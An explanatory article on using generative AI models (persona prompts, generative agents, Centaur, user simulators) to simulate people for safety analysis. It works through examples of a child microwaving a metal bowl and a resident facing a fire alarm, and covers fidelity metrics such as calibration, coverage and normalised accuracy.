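# Generative AI as a simulator of human behaviour in safety analysis

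## Why does safety analysis need simulated people?

A simulated person is a computer model that imitates what a human does or says, so that engineers can study how a system and its users affect each other without putting anyone at risk. Aircraft designers and roboticists have long used simple versions. Many researchers now build them from generative models, which learn from data and produce new samples resembling it, such as passages of text or the paths of cars through a junction. The reliability of a safety test that uses simulated people depends on how closely the model behaves like a real driver, patient or evacuee.

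Safety analysts need simulated people because many systems cause harm only through repeated exchanges with people. The system acts, a person responds, and the system acts again, in what engineers call a feedback loop. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) puts this loop at the centre of its account of AI safety and illustrates it with a car and a chatbot.

A car is travelling fast along a highway towards stopped traffic. If it accelerates, nothing bad happens at first, but soon braking can no longer prevent a crash. How much room it has also depends on whether the drivers ahead sit still, creep forward or change lanes. In another case, a chatbot is helping a child prepare food. It suggests taking a bowl, which is harmless until the child picks a metal one and puts it in the microwave. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl would have removed the hazard several turns before anything could catch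 fire. A check that evaluates each reply separately could pass every reply, because the danger depends on what the child does next.

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs. A need such as not being burned is a constraint that the system must respect at every step, not a preference that the designer can trade against others. To know whether the system will respect that constraint, the designer has to know what the person might do.

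### Older models of people

Engineers who certify interactive machines write down their assumptions about the humans involved. These assumptions form part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers expect the system to be safe. In aircraft collision avoidance, for instance, the domain limits the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply. The analyst then looks for a strategy that keeps the system safe even if an imaginary opponent makes the worst moves those limits allow.

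This method suits aircraft because physics rules out most of what a pilot might otherwise do. It is harder to apply to pedestrians, because someone standing at the kerb could step into the road at any moment, and a car that plans for this at every kerb will drive through town very slowly or not move at all. Bajcsy and Fisac report that, without good human models, the safest available assumption has traditionally been rigidly pessimistic, and that it often makes machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

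Control engineers have tried to narrow their assumptions about what people might do. Some write rules by hand, such as a maximum walking speed. Others assume that people plan towards a goal, so a pedestrian heading for a bus stop will probably take a sensible route. Others fit a statistical model to recordings of people in the setting being analysed. All three methods can shrink the predicted action set, which is the set of human actions that the analyst treats as possible in a given situation, but none has yet given assurances that hold across many contexts.

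Designers of search engines and recommendation systems have had much the same problem. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) describes hand-built user models as easy to interpret but rigid, and fitted models as accurate on familiar data but poor at generalising and in need of a lot of data. Both work best when the user has only a few options, such as clicking a link or ignoring it. A chatbot user can type anything, and a newly launched chatbot has no interaction logs to fit a model to.

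In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed filling this gap with generative models. They pointed to models that already predicted traffic, produced full-body motion for a tennis player, simulated conversations, and played the negotiation game Diplomacy in a way people could not tell from human play. They suggested using such models within the safety analysis that control engineers already use. A designer would describe the situation and the operating assumptions to a language model, sample a wide range of human responses from it, and require the system to stay safe against all of them. A safety filter would enforce this requirement while the system runs by checking each proposed action and replacing any that could lead to unavoidable harm.

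This roadmap's only evidence from language models was a handful of prompts to GPT-4. In one prompt, an assistant talks a child through microwaving popcorn, and neither mentions what the bowl is made of. When asked whether the user might have come to harm, GPT-4 listed unsuitable bowls and plates as the first hazard. Pandya, Bland and colleagues have since built filters for language-model agents and tested them in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

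### Sampling, rollouts and closed loops

A large language model (LLM) generates text by assigning a probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), to every token (word or word piece) that could come next, given the text so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same opening can lead to many different continuations, which the paper pictures as a branching tree. A model of movement can work in a similar way, with positions in place of words.

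A rollout is one simulated run of an interaction from start to finish. In the microwave case, a rollout might begin with the child's question and end when the food is ready or the bowl is sparking. An analyst can run a thousand rollouts and count how many end badly.

The count means little unless the simulation is a closed loop, in which the system and the simulated person react to each other at every step. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the accident is prevented if the chatbot says "microwave-safe". A recording of a real child talking to last year's chatbot cannot show this, because that child was responding to different words. A simulated child can respond to the new words, but it is difficult to ensure that it responds as a real child would.

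### Why a predictor of text might reproduce its authors

A language model isn't told what the people who wrote its training text wanted or knew. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that accurate prediction requires guessing these things anyway. For example, someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient will probably go on to write other odd things about vegetables. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to retain some information about the kind of person who is writing.

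To show that this can happen, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a string of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. A small neural network learned to predict the next statement without author labels. A linear readout of the network's internal state after five statements identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for one of the consistent types, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

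The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, and so was the network's output across many samples, but each article was coherent. Andreas argues that the internet is similar. Real authors are far more than lists of beliefs, though, and the evidence from real text that Andreas could cite in 2022 was narrow. For example, Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked, with 92% accuracy, whether the reviewer was pleased. A reviewer's opinion of a product is quite different from a driver's state of mind at a junction.

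*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, extends the idea by separating the model from the characters it produces. Janus compares the model to a law of physics and the characters, or "simulacra", to the things that law governs. A law of physics applies even to arrangements of matter that have never existed. If the comparison holds, a language model can simulate how situations that nobody has recorded would unfold, as testers of a new product need it to do. Janus also argues that a stronger model need not produce cleverer characters, since a good predictor of people has to predict their mistakes.

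Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a model can play a role without settling on one character in advance. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot normally picks nothing and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If it is asked to reveal the object and that reply is then regenerated, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Simulated people can vary in the same way. Until the text specifies that a simulated child is nine, impatient and alone in the kitchen, different rollouts will produce different children. This suits an analyst who wants a varied population, but makes it harder to follow a particular individual through a long interaction.

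These arguments all describe a model fresh from learning to predict human text. The chatbots that most researchers actually use have gone through further training to make them helpful assistants, and Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this spoils them for the job. They treat the original, pretrained model as a mixture of human speakers. If u is the next utterance, c the conversation so far and z the speaker's unseen state, then

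p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

A pretrained model predicts the next reply by averaging over what each plausible speaker would say, weighted by how likely that speaker is to have produced the conversation so far. Assistant training narrows this mixture towards a single, consistent voice. Kang and colleagues compared seven open-weight models before and after such training, on five collections of real dialogue. Before training, human replies were about as predictable to the models as their own output, whereas afterwards their own output was very predictable and human replies much less so.

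The models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may differ. The pretrained versions also sometimes wandered off the subject or lost track of what the speaker wanted. Still, the result is relevant to janus's claim about mistakes. Balog and Zhai say that one of the main weaknesses of generative simulators is that they are hard to hold to human cognitive limits. Part of that difficulty may come from asking an assistant to play someone who is confused, curt or not listening.

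### Predicting what people write and predicting what they do

Safety analysts care about what people do, but most of a language model's training data is prose. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study that models individual decisions across psychological tasks, says language models depart from human behaviour partly because they are trained to generate text rather than to mimic human decision-making. Janus concedes in *Simulators* that the text a model is trained on "severely underdetermines" the real process that produced it. People seldom write down routine choices, such as which bowl they put in the microwave, and when they do, it may be because something went wrong, such as a fire.

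*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction with simulation in 30 social experiments based on classic human studies. In the prediction test, a language model predicted which way an intervention would change the result. In the simulation test, simulated participants acted out the experiment with and without the intervention, and the researchers compared the average outcomes. On a score for matching the direction found in the human studies, the best model reached 0.847 when predicting and 0.453 when simulating participants. Because the studies are classics, some of the higher score may reflect published findings in the model's training data. The lower score is the better guide to how well a simulation would perform.

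A hypothetical example from the same paper shows how a model can understand people and still simulate them badly. Suppose an intervention raises the chance that a person thinks cooperation is worthwhile from 1/4 to 3/4. Real people cooperate only when they think it worthwhile, so their rate of cooperation also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The simulated people hold the same beliefs at the same rates, but they always cooperate, with or without the intervention, because the model's training rewarded agreeable behaviour.

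A simulation can also reproduce how often each person makes each choice and still get the result of their interaction wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe two players who must make matching choices over two rounds. In the second round, the first player repeats their earlier choice, and the second player sees what it was. A human second player copies that choice, so the pair always match. If a simulated second player does the opposite, they never match. Both the human and simulated players still pick each option half the time, so comparing individual choices would show no difference. Among the 30 experiments, those with longer causal chains tended to replicate worse, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. This is a problem for safety analysis because harm usually occurs at the end of a causal chain.

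The objection has less force against models of movement, because a model trained on recorded trajectories learns from what drivers and pedestrians did, not from written descriptions of it. Such a model can still go wrong when simulated road users start reacting to one another, and it has little data on actions that rarely appear in the recordings.

### Calibration and coverage

Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches real behaviour on a stated measure. Safety work needs at least two such measures. One is calibration, which means that simulated behaviours occur as often as the real ones do, and the other is coverage, which means that the simulation includes every action a real person might plausibly take.

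If 1,000 children follow the chatbot's advice, 990 might use a glass bowl and 10 a metal one. A simulation in which all 1,000 use glass is off by only one percentage point, but it misses the hazard. A simulation in which 500 use metal overstates the danger fiftyfold, but a designer who looks through it will find the problem and fix the chatbot's wording. Estimating how many fires to expect therefore requires calibration, while making sure that no reply leads to a fire requires coverage.

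Language models have trouble with both calibration and coverage. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used simulated participants to repeat nine published experiments on business decisions. The spread of responses often differed from the human data, even with strong commercial models, which is a failure of calibration. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found that when they simply asked a model for diverse people, the results clustered around stereotypes, which is a failure of coverage. They argue that matching the average user gives a false sense of robustness, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures in a stress test.

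To address this, Paglieri and colleagues used an automated search to find programs that write more varied character descriptions. On questionnaires not used in the search, groups of 25 characters from the best program scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible answers, against 0.73 for characters drawn from a dataset built to match United States demographics. They add that an analyst with full coverage can always re-weight the population to match real frequencies, but this works only if someone has measured those frequencies. The characters were also answering survey questions, so the gap between what they say and what they do remains.

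Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal depends on which human actions the model predicts. They ask for a worst-case model of the human "rather than a statistically calibrated one", and their filter does not need to know which plausible action is most likely. But the predicted set must include the plausible actions without including every possible one. A set that includes everything a human body could do makes the car overcautious again. If the set leaves out the metal bowl, the child can still start a fire even when the filter works exactly as designed.

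## How is a language model made to act as a person?

The simplest method is a persona prompt, which is text that tells a language model whom to act as. A prompt such as "You are a 68-year-old woman living alone on the fourth floor" is enough for a single question. In an evacuation or a long chat, a person's next move depends on what has already happened to them, so a program around the model has to keep a record of events and choose which parts to give the model at each step. Researchers can also train the model itself on records of what people have done.

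### One step in a simulated fire

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of this kind, which ran 25 characters in a small video-game town and used a version of ChatGPT to generate what they did and said. The town had no fire alarm, but the same steps would work for simulating how people respond to one. Suppose an analyst wants to know how the residents of a block of flats would respond to an alarm at two in the morning, and invents a resident called Rosa.

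The analyst begins with a paragraph saying that Rosa is 68, walks with a stick and knows the man next door. The program splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory in a list called the memory stream. It then adds an entry for everything Rosa does or notices. Each entry contains a description in ordinary language and the times when the program created and last used the entry.

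When the alarm rings, the program records a new observation. By now the stream may be too long to fit into a prompt, and irrelevant entries can distract the model, so the program gives every entry a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last used the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry is new, on a scale where brushing one's teeth is a 1 and a break-up is a 10. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. To calculate it, the program turns both texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The program then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1.

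Suppose Rosa's stream has only three entries. The language model has rated their importance at 3, 9 and 1, and their similarities to the alarm are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.20. With all three weights set to 1, as Park and colleagues set them, the scores are:

| Rosa's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days ago the alarm rang because of burnt toast | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
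| Her sister lost a flat to a fire (last recalled a month ago) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| She had soup for dinner six hours ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the burnt toast and the sister's fire. If it has room for only one, it will include the burnt toast, which was a false alarm, and the model will generate Rosa's response without the memory of the fire. The scoring formula can therefore affect whether a simulated resident leaves the building. Park and colleagues chose its weights for convenience and did not fit them to human memory.

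The program then summarises Rosa, the time, what she is doing, the observation and the recalled memories, and prompts the model to state whether she should react and, if so, what reaction would be appropriate. An analyst might want to reword this prompt, since what people do in a fire can differ from what is appropriate. The model's output might be that Rosa opens her front door to check for smoke. The program moves her to the door, rewrites the rest of her plan and adds the action to her stream. If she finds her neighbour in the corridor, that becomes the next observation and the cycle repeats. A change in the alarm, such as a spoken message telling people to leave, would enter in the same way, which makes the simulation a closed loop.

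Reflection is one of two further parts of the program that work over longer periods. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in the game, the program shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks which big questions could be answered from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question, asks the model for conclusions and stores these in the stream too. After several false alarms, Rosa's stream might contain the conclusion that she doesn't trust the alarm, and later prompts can include that without listing every incident.

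The other is planning, in which the model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a character who was asked what to do at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00 pm would eat lunch all three times.

To test the architecture, Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. Answers from the full architecture ranked highest. Removing reflection, then planning, then all memory made the answers steadily less believable, and the version without memory ranked below answers that crowdworkers had written in character. This supports the architecture as a way of producing a coherent character. It provides little evidence that characters behave as real people would, because they had no real counterparts and a believable answer can still be one that few people would give.

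Some of the errors would matter when simulating a fire. Characters walked into shops after closing time and into an occupied single-person bathroom because the text given to the model didn't mention those limits. One character remembered planning to discuss an election at a party but was unsure whether there was a party. An evacuation simulation built this way would need to state which doors lock at night.

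### Agents built from interviews

A one-paragraph description omits most details about a person, and the model tends to fill the gaps with typical ones. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), another team led by Park used interview transcripts instead. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate one of them, the researchers put that person's transcript in the prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. They also had the model write notes on each transcript from the viewpoint of several kinds of expert, such as a psychologist and a political scientist, and added the relevant notes to the prompt. Each simulation is a digital twin, meaning that it is built from data about one real person, so researchers can compare its answers with that person's own.

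Shorter descriptions seem to have much less effect. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, put facts such as age, gender, nationality and education into question-and-answer form and placed them before the record of each person's session in a psychology experiment. The added facts barely changed how well the models predicted that person's responses, with effects from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations across models. This held even in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The record included each participant's earlier responses, which may have left little for age or nationality to add. An analyst simulating someone from scratch has no such record, so persona prompts may still be useful, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a line of demographics is enough to simulate a particular person.

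### Training on recorded choices

Prompts and memories leave the model itself unchanged. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) changed the model through further training. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They counted errors only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so the model learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of the experimenters' instructions. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

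The main score in this research is the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the researchers take the probability p that the model gave to what the person actually did, compute −ln p, and average the results. Lower is better, and a score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Centaur's developers tested it on people and experiments that they had kept out of training, and compared it with Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for the particular task:

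| Held-out test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships looking for treasure. The three-option task was less new than it looks, because the training data included two-option versions and others with more than three options. Centaur beat Llama in every row, and with new participants it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

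### The dispute over shortcuts

Critics soon asked how Centaur was making its predictions. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, which a model can exploit without using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task, leaving only the history of choices, and found that Centaur could still outperform specialised models.

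Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made three altered versions of the text for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted what the human participants had chosen. They concluded that it doesn't really understand instructions.

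The "J" test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur predicts the next choice in a transcript, and the transcript showed a participant who plainly wasn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor would disregard the instruction to always press J. The version with only choices is stronger evidence. However, Centaur did significantly worse in all three altered versions than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

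Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance when the researchers removed the instructions from the text. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with vague placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than chance. They did even worse when given only the choice history. The strangeness of the altered text may explain some of this drop, but the drop would be unlikely if the models used only past choices.

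A model that responds to what a participant sees and to the results of their choices may react to a smoke-filled corridor. But a model that makes little use of instructions may fail to adjust to a change that the analyst describes only at the start, such as a new rule against using the lifts.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, arguing that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model reaches them as people do. In some comparisons, other language models predicted choices about as well as Centaur when given a description of one of its standard tasks but no training on it. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) notes that Centaur's developers had toned down their claim to a unified model of cognition by the time *Nature* published their paper. A safety test can use a simulated person whose inner workings are nothing like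 a human's, provided that the behaviour is right. But if the test moves to a situation that nobody has checked, the only reason to trust the new result is that the behaviour was similar in the old situation.

The developers have come closest to replying in their 2026 study, whose many authors include Jian-Qiao Zhu, one of the shortcut critics. (A reporter for Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* had asked the developers about Liu and Ding's results but received no response before publication.) In the new study, Centaur predicted human responses in unfamiliar experiments better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence that Centaur learned something more general than the quirks of the 160 experiments it was trained on. Oh and Gobet's smaller models generalised less well. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of their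 fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

All of these scores measure one-step prediction, in which the model sees everything the real person has done so far and predicts the next choice. In a rollout, the model instead predicts each choice from the simulated person's own earlier choices. Suppose a real resident stays in her flat for nineteen minutes after the alarm and leaves in the twentieth. A model that always predicts "the same as last minute" is right almost every time, but a simulated resident who follows that rule never leaves her flat.

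*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) tested Centaur in this way on three tasks. In one, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. Centaur predicted the choices in this task better than Llama, but when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines. Llama's own play came closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning formula, not from people, although people do switch within several rounds of such a swap.

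Another task did have human data, which show that people explore an uncertain option more when they have several choices left to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this pattern when Namazova and colleagues tested it, although its developers had reported human-like exploration on the same task. Both results may be accurate, because the developers calculated a single exploration score for each run, while Namazova and colleagues measured the share of good choices at each point in the game. The second measure is more informative for safety because an evacuation depends on when people change their minds.

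Centaur's simulations can still be useful in narrower settings. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used them to search for theories of how people weigh the different attributes of an option, and found some that also held for human data. The paper suggests that this worked because the task resembled some of Centaur's training, participants got no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last. A simulated chat or evacuation usually differs in at least the last two respects, because participants get feedback and their choices depend on earlier ones.

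Centaur's training data also does not track individual people across experiments. *Cross-Centaur* addresses this with data from people who completed several tasks, using each person's choices in one task to help predict their choices in another. Analysts would need something similar to simulate a resident who stays recognisably cautious at the alarm, on the stairs and in the street.

### Learning to write the user's side

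Chatbot developers need simulated users, and their chat logs provide plenty of training data. Normally they train a model to produce the assistant's replies to the user's messages. A user language model instead learns to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far, including the vague requests and changes of mind that a helpful assistant would rarely write. Naous and colleagues, who have trained such models, also give the model a short statement of the goal it should pursue as the user.

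Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that a model given only a goal simulates a generic user. Two people who want the same essay edited may behave quite differently, since one may paste it in without comment while the other argues over small changes. Mehri and colleagues therefore describe the user's task in the conversation separately from the habits the person would bring to any conversation. A tester can then combine one user's habits with a new task, or one task with a hundred different sets of habits.

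One method tests a description of a user by having a model act it out. A language model first reads a real conversation and writes a description of the user. A second model plays that user in a new conversation with an assistant, and a judge model compares the simulated user with the original and lists what the description missed. The first model then revises the description. Average fidelity on the judge's ten-point scale rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one round of revision and to 6.10 after ten. Because these rounds take a lot of computation, the researchers trained a small model to write the improved kind of description directly. Its descriptions led to more faithful simulations than those written by GPT-5.5.

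The improvement is large, but the test is favourable. The description comes from the same conversation that the simulation tries to reproduce, and two of the seven datasets consist of conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.4 mini also played the user, the assistant and the judge in the final evaluation, although Mehri and colleagues checked its judgements against human preferences. They also report gains on unseen tasks, which is closer to what someone testing a new chatbot needs.

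### Three ways to read out behaviour

After setting up a model as Rosa, the analyst still has to get an answer from it. Suppose Rosa can (A) stay in bed, (B) check the corridor or (C) leave at once.

One way is to read the token probabilities. The analyst ends the prompt just before the letter of Rosa's choice and looks up the model's probabilities for A, B and C, perhaps 70%, 25% and 5%. This takes a single run and gives an exact figure even for rare actions, which is why researchers use it to score Centaur. It works well only when a short label can stand for each action. If Rosa answers in her own words, the analyst would have to add up the probabilities of every phrase that means the same thing, such as "I'd better get out" and "time to go". Many commercial services also don't reveal these probabilities. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the probabilities depend on that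 reasoning, which can differ from run to run.

Repeated sampling does not require labels. The analyst runs the scene many times and counts what Rosa does. This suits rollouts, since each action changes what happens next, but rare actions take many runs to find. If Rosa does something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 100 independent runs is 37%.

The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, which Namazova and colleagues used, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, so Rosa's 70%, 25% and 5% become roughly 88%, 11% and 0.5%. The lower temperature makes her answers look more consistent, but it also removes about nine-tenths of the cases in which she leaves at once.

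The analyst can also ask the model to state a distribution: "Out of 100 residents like Rosa, how many would stay in bed?" This takes little compute, and the answer can draw on anything the model has learned from published studies of fires. But the model is then forecasting rather than acting as Rosa. Zheng and colleagues found a gap between prediction and simulation, which suggests that the two can give very different results. A stated distribution also leaves out interactions between residents, so it can't show what happens on the stairs. It may be most useful as a check. If the model predicts that 60 in 100 residents would stay in bed and only 5 in 100 simulated residents do, the analyst has a reason to distrust the rollouts.

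Each of the three methods simulates a single resident. To estimate how many people will leave a building, the analyst has to repeat the simulation for a realistic mix of its residents.

### What assistant training does to a simulated person

Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then rewarding replies that human raters prefer or that match an answer key. Raters tend to like replies that are polite, knowledgeable and cooperative. These habits can persist when the model acts as someone else.

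Park and colleagues saw this in their simulated town. A wife greeted her husband formally and ended the conversation with "It was good talking to you as always." Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to the Valentine's Day party she was organising. Neither idea suited her character, but she rarely said no to anyone, and she later said she was very interested in literature. Another character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. She had no way of knowing about the book, and her neighbour had not written it.

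Too much knowledge is a problem even when the facts are right. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics pointed out Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman speed. Centaur isn't an assistant, so this shows that training a model on human choices doesn't automatically give it human limits. If a simulated Rosa remembered the whole evacuation notice and took the correct staircase, almost any building would look safe.

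In their 2026 study, Centaur's developers, Binz and colleagues, measured the effect of assistant training on a much larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. They compared pretrained models from three families with versions that had received further training. Training to follow instructions made models worse at predicting human responses by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training to reason step by step made them worse by 0.14. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the pretrained models improved. Predictions worsened most in tasks on language and reasoning. For reasoning tasks, the researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite the human mistakes that a pretrained model has learned.

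They also checked whether training had only made the models overconfident. If so, the models' most likely answers should have matched people's choices as often as before, but they matched less often. The average losses are small, though. Experiments that mostly record short responses also can't show whether a model is too polite, so that evidence has to come from conversations, such as those in Park's town.

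Further training doesn't have to do this, since training Centaur on human choices made it better at predicting them. But many analysts can only use a commercial assistant and must correct it with instructions. If they tell the model that Rosa is half asleep, stubborn and sick of false alarms, the simulated Rosa will probably stay in bed, but the analysts will have supplied the behaviour that the simulation was meant to reveal.

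## How closely do simulated people match real ones?

Suppose an analyst asks ten residents of Rosa's building how likely they would be to leave at once if the fire alarm rang, on a scale from 1 (certainly stay) to 5 (certainly leave). The analyst then asks a simulated version of each resident the same question and gets these invented results:

| Number of residents | Real answer | Simulated answer |
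|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

Six of the ten simulated residents give the same answer as their real counterparts, so exact agreement is 60%. Some researchers also give partial credit for near misses. They take the average gap between real and simulated answers, divide it by the largest gap the scale allows, and subtract the result from 1. The average gap here is 0.9 points out of a possible 4, which gives an accuracy of 0.775.

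People don't always give the same answer twice. If the residents answered again two weeks later and 80% of their answers stayed the same, the analyst could divide the simulation's 60% accuracy by 80% and report a normalised accuracy of 75%. This means the simulation reproduced the residents' first answers 75% as accurately as the residents did.

Despite these scores, the simulation is seriously wrong about the two residents who would certainly stay. It predicts that one would certainly leave and the other probably would. When most people answer alike, a program can score well just by giving the most common answer. One that answered 5 for everybody here would do even better than the simulation, with an accuracy of 0.80 and a normalised score of 100%.

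Correlation across individuals shows the problem. It measures whether people who give higher answers than others have simulated versions that do the same. In this example it is only 0.22, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

Other measures compare the two groups as wholes, regardless of who gave which answer. The real residents average 4.2 and the simulated ones 4.7. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, is 1.6 for the real residents and about 0.5 for the simulated ones. If the analyst is testing a change, such as replacing the bell with a spoken warning, the relevant measure is how far the average moves in each group. A simulation can get this effect right even if its averages with and without the change are both wrong, as long as both are too high or too low by the same amount.

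### The 85% figure

The best-known result comes from agents that Park's team built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The team tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports that the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a normalised score, so the agents got fewer than 85% of the answers right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual personalities, reports that agents given only a person's demographics scored about 70% on the same measure.

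The team has since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled the 2024 paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The new version gives the raw agreement on 150 GSS questions, from which the normalised scores below follow by division:

| Source of the answer | Agreement | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
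| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from a self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%, which makes a score of 87% less impressive. Still, the interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds. The self-written paragraph adds almost nothing, which is a problem for analysts who rely on short persona prompts.

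The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what people did when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for real payments. The average error was 0.27 when the model had only demographics and 0.29 when it had the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own retest. The simulated players also tended towards the choice that earns the most money, even when real players did not, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. Richer data and training a model on other participants' answers both improved predictions on the GSS, but neither reduced hyper-rationality. Of the study's tests, these games are the closest to the decisions a safety analyst wants to predict.

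### Digital twins in new situations

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their 1,784 participants came from a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then played each person's digital twin, answering the new studies' questions with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

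The researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with an "empty persona" that contained no personal information at all. They measured accuracy with partial credit, as in the example above:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
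| Full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using a person's five hundred answers improved accuracy by 0.014 compared with using no information about them, and the gain over using demographics alone was not statistically significant. The correlation rose more, but at 0.197 it is still weak. The twins' answers account for about 4% (0.197 squared) of the variation between people on a typical outcome.

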